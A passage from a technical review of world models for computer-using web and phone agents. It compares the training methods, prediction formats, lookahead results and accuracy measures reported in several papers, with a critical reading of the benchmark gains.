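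Guan and colleagues took 2,876 transitions for training and 339 for testing from GUI-360, a set of recordings of agents working in Word, Excel and PowerPoint. GPT-5 wrote a reference description for each transition from the screenshots before and after the action. The first model learned to write that description from the earlier screenshot and the action, and the second learned to reproduce the later screenshot. Guan and colleagues suggest that previews stop agents from repeating actions that get them nowhere, but their training and test data leave out transitions in which the screen did not change.

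They then refined the first model with reinforcement learning. For each transition it writes five descriptions, and the training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. The reward is

R = judge score − length penalty

For the judge score, GPT-5 compares eight aspects of the description with the reference and gives each 0, 0.5 or 1. The weights range from 0.6 for the navigation area to 1.5 for the main editing area and add up to 8. A length penalty is subtracted from the judge score. It is zero if the description is 75% to 125% as long as the reference, and grows outside that range to a maximum of 1. For example, if the reference has 80 tokens, a description of 60 to 100 tokens has no penalty. A description of 120 tokens with a judge score of 0.7 has a penalty of (120 − 100)/100 = 0.2, which leaves 0.5.

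These weights suit some actions better than others. The title bar has a weight of 1.0, so a description of Save that is wrong only about the new file name still scores 7/8, or 0.875.

The refinement had a small effect. The judge score rose from 0.603 for the untrained model to 0.683 after ordinary training and 0.688 after reinforcement learning. Guan and colleagues also measured how often an agent that reads only the predicted text chooses the same action as one that sees the real screen. This agreement rose from 0.545 to 0.564 for GPT-4.1-mini and from 0.437 to 0.473 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

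Training the image editor brought clearer progress. One score measures how well the text on the generated screen matches the real text. The untrained editor scored 0.31 when it received only the action and 0.60 when it also received the untrained model's description. Training both models raised the score to 0.72.

In the action-search test, a frozen agent, one whose parameters stay fixed, proposes five actions. The world model predicts the result of each, and the agent chooses one. The score is the share of the 339 test cases in which its choice matches the recorded action in full:

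| Agent | No predictions | Text only | Image only | Image and text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.390 | 0.410 | 0.419 | 0.414 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.436 | 0.428 | 0.442 | 0.409 |
| GPT-4o | 0.456 | 0.463 | 0.472 | 0.462 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.392 | 0.401 | 0.407 | 0.365 |

Guan and colleagues report relative gains of 4% for GPT-4o and 8% for Qwen3-VL-8B, or about five and ten more correct choices out of 339. GPT-4.1-mini made two more correct choices. No agent finished a task in this test. The test also counts any route other than the recorded one as an error, so an agent that pressed Enter instead of clicking Save would be marked wrong.

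The proposer accounts for much of the limit on scores, because the recorded action was missing from its five candidates in 115 to 159 of the 339 cases, depending on the agent. When the recorded action was among the candidates, images raised Qwen3-VL-8B's score from 0.734 to 0.789.

Adding the text to the image lowered the score for all four agents, and two of them did worse than with no predictions. Guan and colleagues suspect that the agents cannot resolve contradictions between the text and the image, or that the errors in each add up. Their images also helped agents more than those from GPT-Image-1.5, which they describe as more faithful. They argue from this that an agent benefits more from knowing that a menu has opened than from seeing it drawn precisely. This may be right, but their table of image quality omits GPT-Image-1.5.

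### Latent vectors

Yu and colleagues argue that choosing an action doesn't require a readable prediction. Their model, based on Qwen3-VL-8B, takes the screenshot, the goal, the last six actions and three candidate actions in one prompt and condenses them into a latent vector of 4,096 numbers that a person can't interpret directly. One output layer, the action head, uses this vector to score each candidate. During training, a second layer, the transition head, uses the same vector to predict a vector representing the next screenshot.

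Such a model can cheat by predicting that nothing changes, since two successive screens often have much in common. Yu and colleagues observed this in models that generate screens, and it grew worse as the real changes became larger. Their training objective therefore rewards a prediction p for being close to the vector z′ of the real next screen and far from a set of wrong answers n:

L = −log [ exp(p·z′/τ) / (exp(p·z′/τ) + Σ exp(p·n/τ)) ]

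All vectors have length 1, so p·z′ measures how similar p and z′ are, and τ = 0.07 sets how sharply the objective separates the right answer from the wrong ones. The wrong answers include the current screen and up to 384 vectors from other examples. In the Save example, including the current screen would penalize a prediction in which the dialog is still open. But Cancel also closes the dialog, so to distinguish it from Save, the model needs wrong answers that closely resemble the right one.

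Yu and colleagues discard the transition head when the agent runs, which leaves an evaluator that was trained partly on prediction but no longer predicts the next state. The evaluator might give Save a high score and Cancel a low one, but it cannot show that Save opens a dialog about replacing a file. Even during training, the model predicts only the screen that follows the recorded action, not one for each candidate action.

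This makes it fast. For GPT-5.6 on recorded tasks, the run time was 98.9% lower than with the diffusion model and 84% lower than with Code2World. On AndroidWorld, the success rates and run times per task were:

| Agent | No world model | Code2World | Diffusion | Latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 54.5% (127) | 56.3% (371) | 53.6% (2,320) | 61.6% (141) |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 58.9% (169) | 58.0% (482) | 55.8% (2,490) | 63.4% (228) |
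| Qwen3-VL-8B | 27.7% (126) | 28.6% (520) | 33.9% (790) | 40.2% (224) |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 42.0% (704) | 43.8% (1,454) | 38.4% (3,155) | 46.4% (960) |

The abstract reports success up to 40.6% higher with the latent model than with models that predict screens. This is the relative difference between 40.2% and 28.6% for Qwen3-VL-8B. The corresponding figure for recorded tasks, 31.9%, comes from an agent whose accuracy was 40.4% alone, 31.8% with Code2World and 42.0% with the latent model. Most of that advantage exists because Code2World lowered the agent's accuracy. On GUI-Odyssey, a set of recorded tasks from outside the training data, the latent model raised one agent's score by 1.0 point and another's by less than 0.1, compared with using no world model.

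A further experiment measured the effects of scoring and prediction separately. With Qwen3-VL-8B on AndroidWorld, the action head alone raised success from 27.7% to 36.4%. Adding the transition head in training raised it to 38.2%, and adding the contrast with wrong answers raised it to 40.2%. About 70% of the improvement came from training a model to score candidates. The remaining 3.8 points, or roughly four tasks, depended on predicting the next screen.

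### Four formats in the same agents

Formats are hard to compare across these papers because the agents, training data and tests differ. Xu and colleagues trained delta-text, full-text, code and diffusion models on the same phone recordings and tested them in the same agents. For reconstruction, they scored the text formats on one benchmark and the image formats on another, so the text and image scores cannot be compared directly. Of the image formats, code was clearly more faithful than diffusion, scoring 85.4 against 62.6.

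In the offline test, the agent proposed three actions for a recorded screen, and a judge used the predictions to pick one. Code gave the best result for five of the six agents, but usually by very little. On its own, Qwen3-VL-8B chose the recorded action 66.6% of the time. This rose to 67.3% with delta text, 67.4% with full text and 67.6% with code, but fell to 62.1% with diffusion. GPT-5.4 gained more from code, rising from 70.4% to 74.7%, while delta text lowered its accuracy slightly.

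Gemini 3 Flash improved much more, from 46.4% to 71.6% with code. However, 71.6% is also the share of cases in which at least one of the three candidates was right, and the two figures match to the second decimal in each of the three subsets. To score that high, the judge would have had to pick the right candidate every time there was one, and a copying error in the table seems at least as likely.

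The order changed when the agents had to complete whole tasks on AndroidWorld, whose apps were not in the world models' training data:

| Agent | No world model | Delta text | Full text | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 40.1% | 44.6% | 39.0% | 41.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 50.9% | 53.2% | 52.2% | 49.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.6% | 66.6% | 67.9% | 53.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 56.0% | 63.8% | 60.3% | 58.6% |

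In this test, delta text beat code for every agent with about a quarter of the tokens, even though code was the most faithful image format. Xu and colleagues did not include diffusion in the test. They trace much of code's weakness to tasks that involve entering or editing text, where the rendered screen can miss a small change and mislead the judge about progress. In the Save example, a wrong title bar in an otherwise accurate picture would be such a miss. The unfamiliar apps may also matter, because a model that draws a whole screen has to guess more of it than one that only describes a change.

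The gains are less certain than the ranking. As in SimuRA's test, the agents with a world model had more candidates to choose from, here three instead of one. Gemini 3 Flash also chose among the candidates for them, and no run used the same candidates and judge without predictions.

The results also depend on the agent program. The table uses M3A, which is fairly simple. Mobile-Agent-v3.5 has more built-in reasoning and self-checking, and Qwen3-VL-8B reached a 57.2% success rate with it without a world model. Adding predictions in any format lowered the success rate, to 55.2% with delta text, 51.9% with full text and 51.1% with code. Ashok and colleagues found a similar result when they gave imperfect predictions to a strong agent in WebShop.

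### When the agent sees the prediction

In all of these tests, the agent proposes actions before the world model makes its predictions. Xu and colleagues found that phone agents are very confident and often propose the same action three times, which leaves little to choose from. They measured confidence with entropy, which is low when a model puts nearly all its probability on one answer. Qwen3-VL-8B's entropy averaged 0.08 on AndroidControl, compared with 0.34 on a test of calling software tools.

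They therefore tried several ways of using the predictions on AITZ, a set of recorded phone tasks. Qwen3-VL-8B chose the right action in 56.0% of steps without a world model. With one, the figures were:

| Use of the predictions | Delta text | Full text | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B judges the candidates | 56.7% | 56.5% | 58.2% |
| Gemini judges the candidates | 56.9% | 59.7% | 61.1% |
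| The agent reconsiders its action | 56.8% | 57.1% | 61.5% |
| The agent reconsiders only when unsure | 60.9% | 61.3% | 60.9% |
| The agent sees the result of every option first | 67.7% | 68.6% | 70.4% |

For both text formats, reconsidering only when unsure worked better than reconsidering every time, and the agent called the world model in about one step in eight. With full text, this approach used about 29,000 tokens, compared with 97,000 when Qwen3-VL-8B judged the candidates.

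In the last row, the world model predicts what would follow from each element on the screen, about 35 on average, before the agent has proposed anything. In the dialog, those elements would include Save, Cancel, the file-name box and every other control. When the world model predicts code, this method scores 70.4%, above the 66.0% that a perfect judge could reach by choosing among nine of the agent's own proposals, so it finds correct actions that the agent did not propose. It also used 1.6 million tokens, compared with 29,000 for the plain agent, and it relies on the element lists that AITZ supplies.

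Having more candidates also favours images over text. As the number of proposals rose to 16, the code format kept getting more accurate, but the text formats did not keep pace. Xu and colleagues explain that the text predictions become hard to tell apart. "The dialog closes" describes the result of clicking either Save or Cancel, whereas accurate pictures of the two results would differ in the title bar.

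Another experiment used the code model's predictions to train the agent before it runs. Qwen3-VL-8B practised on screens the code model generated, then trained on the attempts that GPT-5.4 judged good enough. Its success on AndroidWorld rose from 40.1% to 45.0%, but fell back to 41.6% with longer training. On AndroidControl's recordings, accuracy dropped from 40.2% to 28.7%, mostly because of misplaced clicks. The code model tends to simplify layouts and put buttons near the middle of the screen, and the agent had learned to click there.

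## How world models for interfaces are trained

A general-purpose language model can predict what a click will do without any training, and switching its output from a list of changes to a full page takes only a new prompt. But an agent needs several predictions for each action, and calling a large model for every one is slow and expensive. Gu and colleagues therefore trained a smaller world model, Dreamer-7B, after their first experiments with GPT-4o. They compared it with two open models that they only prompted, using the WebDreamer loop each time. The agent's success rates were:

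| World model | VisualWebArena | Online-Mind2Web | Mind2Web-Live |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (reactive agent) | 17.6% | 26.0% | 20.2% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, prompted | 17.2% | 31.0% | 19.2% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B, prompted | 21.0% | 31.0% | 18.3% |
| Dreamer-7B | 21.9% | 35.0% | 24.0% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 23.6% | 37.0% | 25.0% |

Dreamer-7B is a further-trained version of Qwen2-VL-7B. Before this training, the agent scored slightly lower with the model's predictions than without them on two of the three benchmarks. Training added four to five points on each and brought the model within two points of GPT-4o.

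### Learning to write the next page

The usual training example is a triple (s, a, s′): the page before an action, the action, and the page that followed. Any recorded browser session contains such triples, and nobody has to label them, because the website itself supplies the right answer. The model reads s and a and learns to write s′ one token at a time. If x₁, x₂ and so on are the tokens of s′, the loss is

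L = −Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁, s, a)

It is low when the model gives a high probability to each token of the real next page.

Most of the tokens a world model predicts for the next page already appear in the current one. *Web Agents with World Models* (Chae, Kim et al., 2024) reports an average of about 4,000 tokens per accessibility tree. Suppose a click opens a menu and changes 40 of them. If the model gives each of the 3,960 unchanged tokens a probability of 0.99 and each of the 40 new ones a probability of 0.37, each group adds about 40 to the total loss. Raising the probability of the unchanged tokens to 0.999 lowers the loss by about 36, and so does raising that of the new tokens to 0.90. The model can therefore reduce its loss as much by copying slightly more accurately as by learning what the menu contains.

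A large model with enough data eventually copies the unchanged parts of a page almost perfectly, so most of the remaining loss comes from new content. Some of that content, such as the products on a page of search results, is impossible to predict, but the loss penalises a wrong product name just as it does a wrong menu entry.

### WMA: training on the differences

Before training anything, Chae's group tested whether the language models of 2024 could already tell which page an action would lead to. They gave four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a page, the correct action and two possible next pages, one real and the other a similar-looking page from the same recording. The models chose correctly 54.75% of the time on average, when guessing would give 50%.

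In another test, the models had to pick the correct action from ten candidates. GPT-4o succeeded 53% of the time when it saw only the current page, and 73% when it also saw the real page each action led to. An accurate world model would therefore have helped it choose the correct action more often.

To train their world model, Chae and colleagues replaced the next page in each training triple with a description of what had changed. An algorithm pairs the elements of the two pages so that the total mismatch is as small as possible, much as MobileDreamer does to grade its predictions. A program then uses the pairing to list the updated, deleted and added elements. For a click on "Add to Cart", the list might contain an updated cart counter and an added confirmation message. A language model rewrites the list as prose, and the world model learns to produce that prose from the earlier page, the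 action and the user's instruction. A summary of the next page would also have shortened the target, but much of it would still describe things that had not changed.

The training data came from WebArena's sites. A language model wrote 870 instructions, and a GPT-4o-mini agent attempted each several times, which gave about 14,000 examples. The world model was Llama-3.1-8B, small enough to run on a single graphics card.

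On WebArena, with at most five actions per task, lookahead with this model raised GPT-4o's success from 12.8% to 16.6% and GPT-4o-mini's from 9.4% to 13.5%. A smaller experiment compared training targets on 200 tasks. GPT-4o-mini solved 18.0% of these tasks when the evaluator received no predictions and 17.5% with predictions from a prompted model. A world model trained to write the full accessibility tree lowered success to 14.5%, while the one trained on differences raised it to 22.0%. GPT-4o-mini solved 15 more tasks with the second trained model than with the first, so the format of the target probably mattered a good deal.

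These agents are weak by current standards, but world models still need training. In the 2026 WebShop test by Ashok and colleagues, predictions from a prompted world model made Gemma-4-31B perform much worse, and only predictions from a fine-tuned one helped.

### Dreamer-7B: millions of random clicks

WMA was trained on a handful of sites that its developers could run themselves. Gu and colleagues wanted Dreamer-7B to work on sites it had never seen, so they collected training data with a program that starts from addresses in the October 2024 index of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and performs random actions. It clicks most often, as people do, and is more likely to choose elements that have just appeared, such as a button inside a menu that the previous action opened. When it reaches a search box, GPT-3.5 supplies a plausible query.

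The program takes a screenshot before and after each action and draws a red box around the element the action targeted. Qwen2-VL-72B, a much larger model than the one being trained, receives both screenshots and describes the element and the change. The small model is then trained to predict that description from the first screenshot and the action alone.

After removing failed actions, blocked pages and potentially harmful content, the group had 3.16 million examples from 1.25 million web addresses. Clicks make up 84% of them, and typing only 7%. The average example comes from the fourth or fifth action in a visit.

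This method has a low cost per example but limits what the model can learn. The prompt specifies a high-level description without trivial details, so the larger model might leave out the exact total on an order page. A random walk through public pages also rarely reaches a checkout with a full cart and a logged-in customer, so the data must contain few examples of the actions whose consequences matter most.

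The group chose the final version of the model with a ranking test on the 141 decision points described earlier, because running a full benchmark on every intermediate version would have taken too long. With Dreamer-7B's predictions, the correct action scored at least as high as every wrong one at 83.0% of the points, compared with 80.9% for both GPT-4o and the untrained Qwen2-VL-7B. The difference is three decision points, and the group had also used this test to pick the model, so the success rates on whole tasks are better evidence that training helped.

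The group then continued training on each of VisualWebArena's three sites separately, with 25,000 new examples per site. They left out searches whose queries appear in the test tasks. Overall success rose from 21.9% to 23.2%, a gain of three tasks out of 233. It rose from 21.4% to 25.0% on the classifieds site and from 25.4% to 26.3% in the shop, but stayed at 15.9% on the Reddit-style forum. The group suspects that forum pages are too dense for a model of this size to read, and that actions on them change little besides the text. GPT-4o also scores 23.2% in the same table, although the group writes that the specialised models surpass it.

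### WebWorld and WebEvolver: choosing what to learn from

*WebWorld* (Xiao, Tu et al., 2026) returned to predicting full pages, with far more data than WMA had. Random crawlers recorded 293,000 trajectories of three to ten steps. Language-model agents that set their own goals recorded 38,000 longer ones, and agents with assigned tasks added 94,000 successful runs. Copies in other page formats, public recordings and general text bring the total to 1.06 million. The models have 8 to 32 billion parameters and can use up to 30 turns of history, which may show, for example, what the agent has put in the cart when the current page does not.

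Xiao and colleagues removed every transition in which the page did not change from the training data, partly because slow connections cause many of them. They also kept only successful runs from the agents with assigned tasks. The data therefore contains no clicks that do nothing and comparatively few plans that fail, a bias that matters for lookahead. They report that the model's predictions are too optimistic and tend to give the agent the outcome it was trying to reach. The data selection may be one reason. Another may be that the model receives the task as well as the action, although a website responds to a click the same way whatever the user's goal is.

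The gains from lookahead were small. On MiniWoB++, a set of short browser exercises, an agent scored 64.3 without lookahead and 65.5 when GPT-4o compared WebWorld's predictions in pairs. With GPT-5 as the world model and GPT-4o still as the judge, it scored 64.5. The best result, 67.5, came from combining WebWorld with GPT-5 as the judge, but no run used GPT-5 as the judge without predictions. The standard error on this benchmark is about 1.9 points, and only the best result beat the score without lookahead by more than that. Xiao and his co-workers conclude that world models are more useful for producing training data than for lookahead.

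*WebEvolver* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains its world model on the pages that its own agent visits. A Llama-3.3-70B agent attempted 1,516 requests, and the same model judged which runs were successful. *WebEvolver* retrained the agent on the successful runs and trained a separate copy of Llama to predict the pages in them, then repeated the cycle with the improved agent. GPT-4o's overall score for the predictions rose from 38.8% before training to 43.2% after one round and 51.8% after two. The final agent also trained on practice runs that the world model generated for requests the agent had failed.

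The final agent solved 42.5% of 473 tasks from WebVoyager, a benchmark of live websites. Looking one step ahead raised this to 46.2%, and looking two steps ahead raised it to 51.4%. GPT-4o scored the predicted outcomes, so part of the improvement could come from its scoring. However, when GPT-4o both made the predictions and scored them, success was only 44.6%. On 53 tasks from Mind2Web-Live, looking one step ahead raised success from 22.6% to 28.3%, but looking two steps ahead raised it only to 24.5%. The difference between one step and two is about two tasks.

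Training the world model on the agent's own visits exposes it to pages like those it will have to predict. The 2026 survey *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* lists several later systems in which the agent and the world model develop together, including COMAP, which uses predicted feedback to refine the agent's actions. But WebEvolver's formula for training the world model uses successful runs, and lookahead also requires predicting the results of bad candidate actions.

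### Behaviour consistency: would the agent do the same next?

All of these models learn to make predictions that resemble either the real page or a description of it. This includes the reinforcement learning for the Computer-Using World Model, where the reward compares each description with a reference. But a prediction can closely resemble the real page and still omit what the agent needs. Suppose that, for a search for the waterproof sneakers, one prediction reproduces the whole results page except for the pair the agent needs, while another includes that pair but leaves out five irrelevant products. The first has more text in common with the real page, but an agent that reads it would not know that the right shoes are there.

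Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond State Consistency*, want a predicted page to make the agent act as it would on the real one. Ideally, every possible next action would be equally likely on both pages. Checking them all is impractical, so the reward considers only the next action in the recording, a*:

ℓ(s) = (1/|a*|) · log π(a* | h, s)

R = −|ℓ(ŝ) − ℓ(s)|

Here s is the real page, ŝ the predicted page, h the history, and |a*| the number of tokens in the action a*. π is the probability that the reference agent, a fixed language model, assigns to that action. Suppose the reference agent assigns the click on the right sneakers an average probability of 0.8 per token on the real page. If the predicted page omits those sneakers and the probability falls to 0.1, the reward is −2.08. If it omits only irrelevant products and the probability falls to 0.75, the reward is −0.06. A prediction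 that raises the probability above 0.8 is also penalized, because it makes the right choice more obvious than it is on the real page.

To check their measure, which runs from 0 to 1, Huang and colleagues deleted parts of real pages. The measure averaged 0.76 for pages that had lost irrelevant content and 0.10 for pages that had lost the target. A score based on shared words was higher for the pages without the target (0.96) than for the pages without the irrelevant content (0.80). GPT-4o, used as a judge, also rated the pages without the target higher.

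They then used the reward to train a world model that had already learned to predict next states in WebShop, with the same kind of reinforcement learning as for the Computer-Using World Model. They chose 4,321 hard examples, on which the existing model's predictions had little text in common with the real pages. They trained a second model the same way for TextWorld, a collection of text adventure games, with 6,000 examples.

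To evaluate the results, the group let agents act inside the world model and then replayed their actions in the real environment. The success rate of the replays, divided by the agent's success rate when it acts there directly, is the consistency ratio. It can exceed 1, because a replay may solve a task that the agent fails by itself. The group's main measure is stricter. It takes only the tasks that an agent solves directly and gives the share that the replay solves too. On 200 WebShop tasks, the results were:

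| Agent | Next-state training only | Plus shared-words reward | Plus behaviour reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.345 | 0.310 | 0.483 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.455 | 0.424 | 0.485 |
| GPT-4o | 0.760 | 0.763 | 0.840 |
| GPT-5 | 0.730 | 0.740 | 0.740 |

These ratios are based on few tasks. Qwen3-8B solved only 29 of the 200 directly, so the largest improvement in the table comes from four tasks, and the improvements for Qwen3-32B and GPT-5 come from one task each. The group also trained each model only once. Still, across two environments, two base models and four agents, the behaviour reward raised the ratio in 13 of 16 combinations and never lowered it.

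The results also depend on the reference agent. The main experiment used Qwen3-8B, which also gained the most as an agent. When the group used Ministral-3-8B as the reference instead, Qwen3-8B's ratio fell back to 0.345, while GPT-5's rose to 0.782. The training apparently fits the world model to some agents better than to others.

The reward made simulations less lenient. In TextWorld, the very weak Qwen3-0.6B appeared to solve 42.5% of the tasks inside the original world model but failed those same tasks in the real game. After the additional training, this share fell to 9.5%.

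Adding lookahead produced most of the gain in task success, and the behaviour reward added only a little. With five candidates per step, predictions from the original world model raised Qwen3-8B's success rate in WebShop from 14.5% to 24.0%, and training the world model with the behaviour reward raised it to 25.5%. GPT-4o's success rate rose from 19.0% to 26.0%, and then to 26.5%.

One reason may be that the reward depends on what the agent would do next, while lookahead requires judging whether an outcome is good. Suppose the agent buys the white sneakers by mistake, and the world model predicts a confirmation page for the black-and-blue pair. If the recorded next action is to stop, and the reference agent would be equally likely to stop on either page, the prediction gets a perfect reward.

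### Discriminative World Models: which action led here?

An ordinary recording shows the result of only one action on each page. *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026) therefore combines recordings from Go-Browse, a collection of agent runs on WebArena's sites in which different runs often pass through the same page. Merging these shared pages produces 7,730 decision points where the results of two or more actions are known, which yield 30,920 pairs of outcomes.

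The world model, based on Qwen3-8B, reads a page and an action and writes a prediction ẑ in any style it likes. A judge, Qwen3-32B, then sees the prediction and two real pages in random order: s₁, which the action led to, and s₂, which a different action led to. It has to decide which page the prediction describes. The reward is

R = 1[J(ẑ, s₁, s₂) = s₁] + 0.4 · F

where J is the judge's choice, the bracket counts as 1 if that choice is correct and 0 otherwise, and F rewards output in the required format. Copying the current page is right only about half the time, because the copy fits both outcomes about equally well and the judge has to guess. Yu and colleagues' latent model also learned by contrast with wrong answers, but those came from the current screen and from other examples. Here, the wrong answer is the result of a real alternative, as Cancel is to Save.

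On new pairs from the same five sites, the judge picked the right page this often:

| World model | Qwen3-32B as judge | GPT-4o as judge | Llama-3.1-70B as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminative model | 80.8% | 81.3% | 79.3% |
| Dreamer-7B | 74.5% | 76.9% | 76.1% |
| WebWorld-8B | 70.2% | 74.1% | 76.0% |

The lead is smaller with judges that were not used in training. The discriminative model also had an advantage because it was trained on these sites, while the other two were trained on the open web. Dreamer-7B was trained on screenshots, but this benchmark stores pages as accessibility trees.

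For a fairer comparison, the paper trains Qwen3-8B on the same data to write the full accessibility tree. That model scored 47.8%, no better than guessing and well below the 62.9% that Qwen3-8B reached without training. The paper attributes the difference between this model and its own to the training objective. But the output format also differs, since this model writes whole pages and the paper's own averages 92 tokens per prediction. WMA's results had already shown that predicting full trees can hurt performance. The paper does not compare against a model trained on the same data to describe changes, as WMA was, which would show how much the new reward adds.

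The model can also earn the reward by repeating the name of the link, because the judge's input does not include the action. In one of the paper's examples, the agent clicks "Catalog" in a shop's admin panel, and the model predicts that the page will display the catalog section. This prediction is correct and is enough to identify the page, but it adds little information for an evaluator that already has the link the agent would click.

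Ranking actions is a more demanding test because the ranking model is also given the actions. In WebPRMBench, it must rank one good action above four bad ones. A Qwen2.5-7B model trained for this succeeded 55.8% of the time without predictions, 67.6% with WebWorld's predictions and 72.7% with the discriminative model's. WebArbiter-7B, an evaluator that uses no predictions but has more elaborate training in reasoning, reached 74.6%.

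The final experiment used GPT-4o as the agent on the 165 tasks of WebArena-Lite. It solved 13.9% when acting directly, 21.8% when it proposed five actions and chose among them without predictions, and 28.5% when it chose with predictions. Unlike in several earlier comparisons, the agent had the same number of candidates with and without predictions, so the last gain of 6.7 points, or 11 tasks, is not just due to having more options. However, the experiment tested no other world model, so the gain may not be due entirely to the new objective. GPT-4o is also a weak agent by now, and ATLAS reached 63.0% on the same tasks with Claude 4 Sonnet.

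## How accurate the predictions are over one step and over many

The last two sections report scores from tests that measure different things, so a prediction can pass one test and fail another. With a horizon of 1, an agent needs a correct prediction of a single page. If the horizon is longer, or the agent works through a whole task inside the world model, each prediction must also be consistent with the earlier ones.

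### What each measure counts

Suppose an agent has put the black-and-blue sneakers in its cart and now opens the cart. The real page shows that pair, a total of 80 dollars and twelve recommended products. Prediction A shows the right pair and total but made-up recommendations. Prediction B shows all the right recommendations but the white pair. The agent could safely act on A, while B might lead it to remove the correct pair.

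Exact match counts a prediction as correct only if its text is identical to the real text, so A and B both fail. The measure is easy to compute and needs no judge, but it counts harmless differences in wording as errors. In one text adventure, examining a wooden door produces the reply "it is what it is, a wooden door". A world model predicted instead that the door looks well-built. The difference doesn't matter to the player, but exact match counts the prediction as wrong.

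Word overlap gives partial credit for the words two texts share, usually as an F1 score. It would rank B above A, because twelve product names contain far more words than one colour. Huang and colleagues saw the same problem when they deleted parts of real pages.

Another test is to pick which of two candidate pages, one of them real, follows from the action. Chae and colleagues used it on prompted models, and Mei and colleagues used a related choice between whole sequences of pages. The difficulty depends on the wrong candidate. If it is a page of search results, both A and B are good enough to identify the cart. The flaw in B would show only if the wrong candidate were a second cart with the white pair in it.

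A language model used as a judge can give credit for a paraphrase and give more weight to what matters, so it may well score A higher. But its scores depend on its instructions and on how well it detects small errors. For example, Guan and colleagues' weights barely penalise a wrong file name.

Image similarity metrics use a vision model to turn two screenshots into vectors, then measure the angle between them. This detects a garbled screen or the wrong app, but a single wrong word in a cart hardly changes the vector.

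Huang and colleagues used replay, which repeats in the real environment the actions an agent took inside the world model. Replay tests those actions instead of the predicted pages, so differences in wording between predicted and real pages don't matter. However, it needs an environment that can be reset, and it doesn't show which prediction was wrong. An agent can also pass with poor predictions if it would have chosen the same actions anyway.

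Early work mostly measured how accurate predictions were over a single step. In *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?*, Wang, Todd and colleagues (2024) prompted language models to predict how actions change the state of small text games.

### One step: prompting compared with fine-tuning

In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured both one-step accuracy and replay for the same world models in five environments. Three are text games: ALFWorld, with household tasks such as cooling a mug; SciWorld, with simple laboratory experiments; and TextWorld, with text adventures. The fourth is WebShop. The fifth is StableToolBench, a collection of online services, where the model has to predict how a service responds to a request.

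A GPT-4o agent produced the training data, with 40,000 runs for each game and 70,000 for WebShop, including the runs in which it failed. StableToolBench supplied 160,000 single requests. The group fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B to read the history and the latest action and to write the next observation, along with whether the task was now complete. They compared these with seven prompted models, from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The share of exact matches was:

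| Environment | Prompted, no examples | Prompted, three examples | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 35–65% | 57–77% | over 99% |
| SciWorld | 13–57% | 49–73% | 99% |
| TextWorld | 0–18% | 11–49% | 70–71% |
| WebShop | 46–59% | 57–66% | 77–79% |
| StableToolBench | 0% | 0% | 49% |

Fine-tuning a small model gave more accurate predictions than prompting a much larger one in every environment. Part of the difference is probably familiarity with how the environment words its replies. GPT-5's accuracy rose from 13% to 49% in SciWorld and from 9% to 44% in TextWorld after it saw three examples. Three examples teach a model little about how substances melt, but they show how the game phrases its replies.

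Another reason for the near-perfect scores in ALFWorld and SciWorld is that the world model receives the full starting state, which the agent never sees. In ALFWorld this includes the contents of every closed cabinet, so when the agent opens cabinet 3 and finds a mug, the model only had to look up the mug in its input. The model doesn't receive this information for TextWorld, WebShop or StableToolBench.

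The 77–79% accuracy on WebShop is an average over steps that differ greatly in difficulty. In an example purchase, the text of the product page looks the same before and after the agent chooses a size, so a model that copies the page gets that step right. After a search, the model has to name products that it cannot see. An agent comparing queries most needs to know these search results, but the average doesn't show how accurately the model predicts them.

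On StableToolBench, a prediction can have the right format but the wrong content. When asked for the codes of banks in Japan, the world model returned a correctly formatted list of four banks with codes such as 01234567, while the real codes look like AEONJPJTXXX. The fine-tuned models scored 79% by word overlap and 49% by exact match. The prompted models scored between 6% and 14%.

In the games, accuracy levelled off at about 20,000 runs of training data, and a model with 1.5 billion parameters did nearly as well as one with 7 billion. In WebShop, accuracy levelled off at about 70,000 runs, while in StableToolBench it was still improving at 160,000. Training one model on several environments at once, with 1,000 examples from each, raised accuracy most clearly in TextWorld and WebShop, but accuracy in StableToolBench was higher with a model trained on it alone.

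### Many steps: replaying the simulated actions

For longer simulations, Li and colleagues used the consistency ratio, which divides the success rate of the replayed actions by the success rate of acting directly. In WebShop, GPT-4o completed 29.4% of tasks when it acted in the shop itself. When it acted inside the Qwen world model and the group replayed its actions in the shop, 16.5% succeeded. The ratio is 16.5/29.4 = 0.56. With the same world model, the ratios for all seven agents were:

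| Agent | ALFWorld | SciWorld | TextWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.16 |
| GPT-4o | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.04 | 1.07 | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| GPT-5 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.04 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| Average | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.67 |

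These ratios are much better than the one-step scores would suggest. If every mismatch ruined a run, a seven-step purchase at 79% accuracy per step would succeed only 19% of the time (0.79⁷). Many of the mismatches must therefore be harmless, such as an irrelevant product in a list or a door described in different words.

The group calculated its average ratios by dividing average replay success by average direct success, which gives more weight to agents that succeed often. The plain mean of the seven WebShop ratios is 0.59. Each ratio also compares only totals, so an agent that solves one set of tasks directly and an equal number of entirely different tasks by replay still scores 1. Huang and colleagues therefore counted only the tasks that an agent solves directly.

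TextWorld's 0.92 is weaker evidence than it looks. In the group's published example, the instructions list nearly every move in order: open the trunk, take the key, unlock the door, go east. An agent could follow such a list while making little use of the predicted replies.

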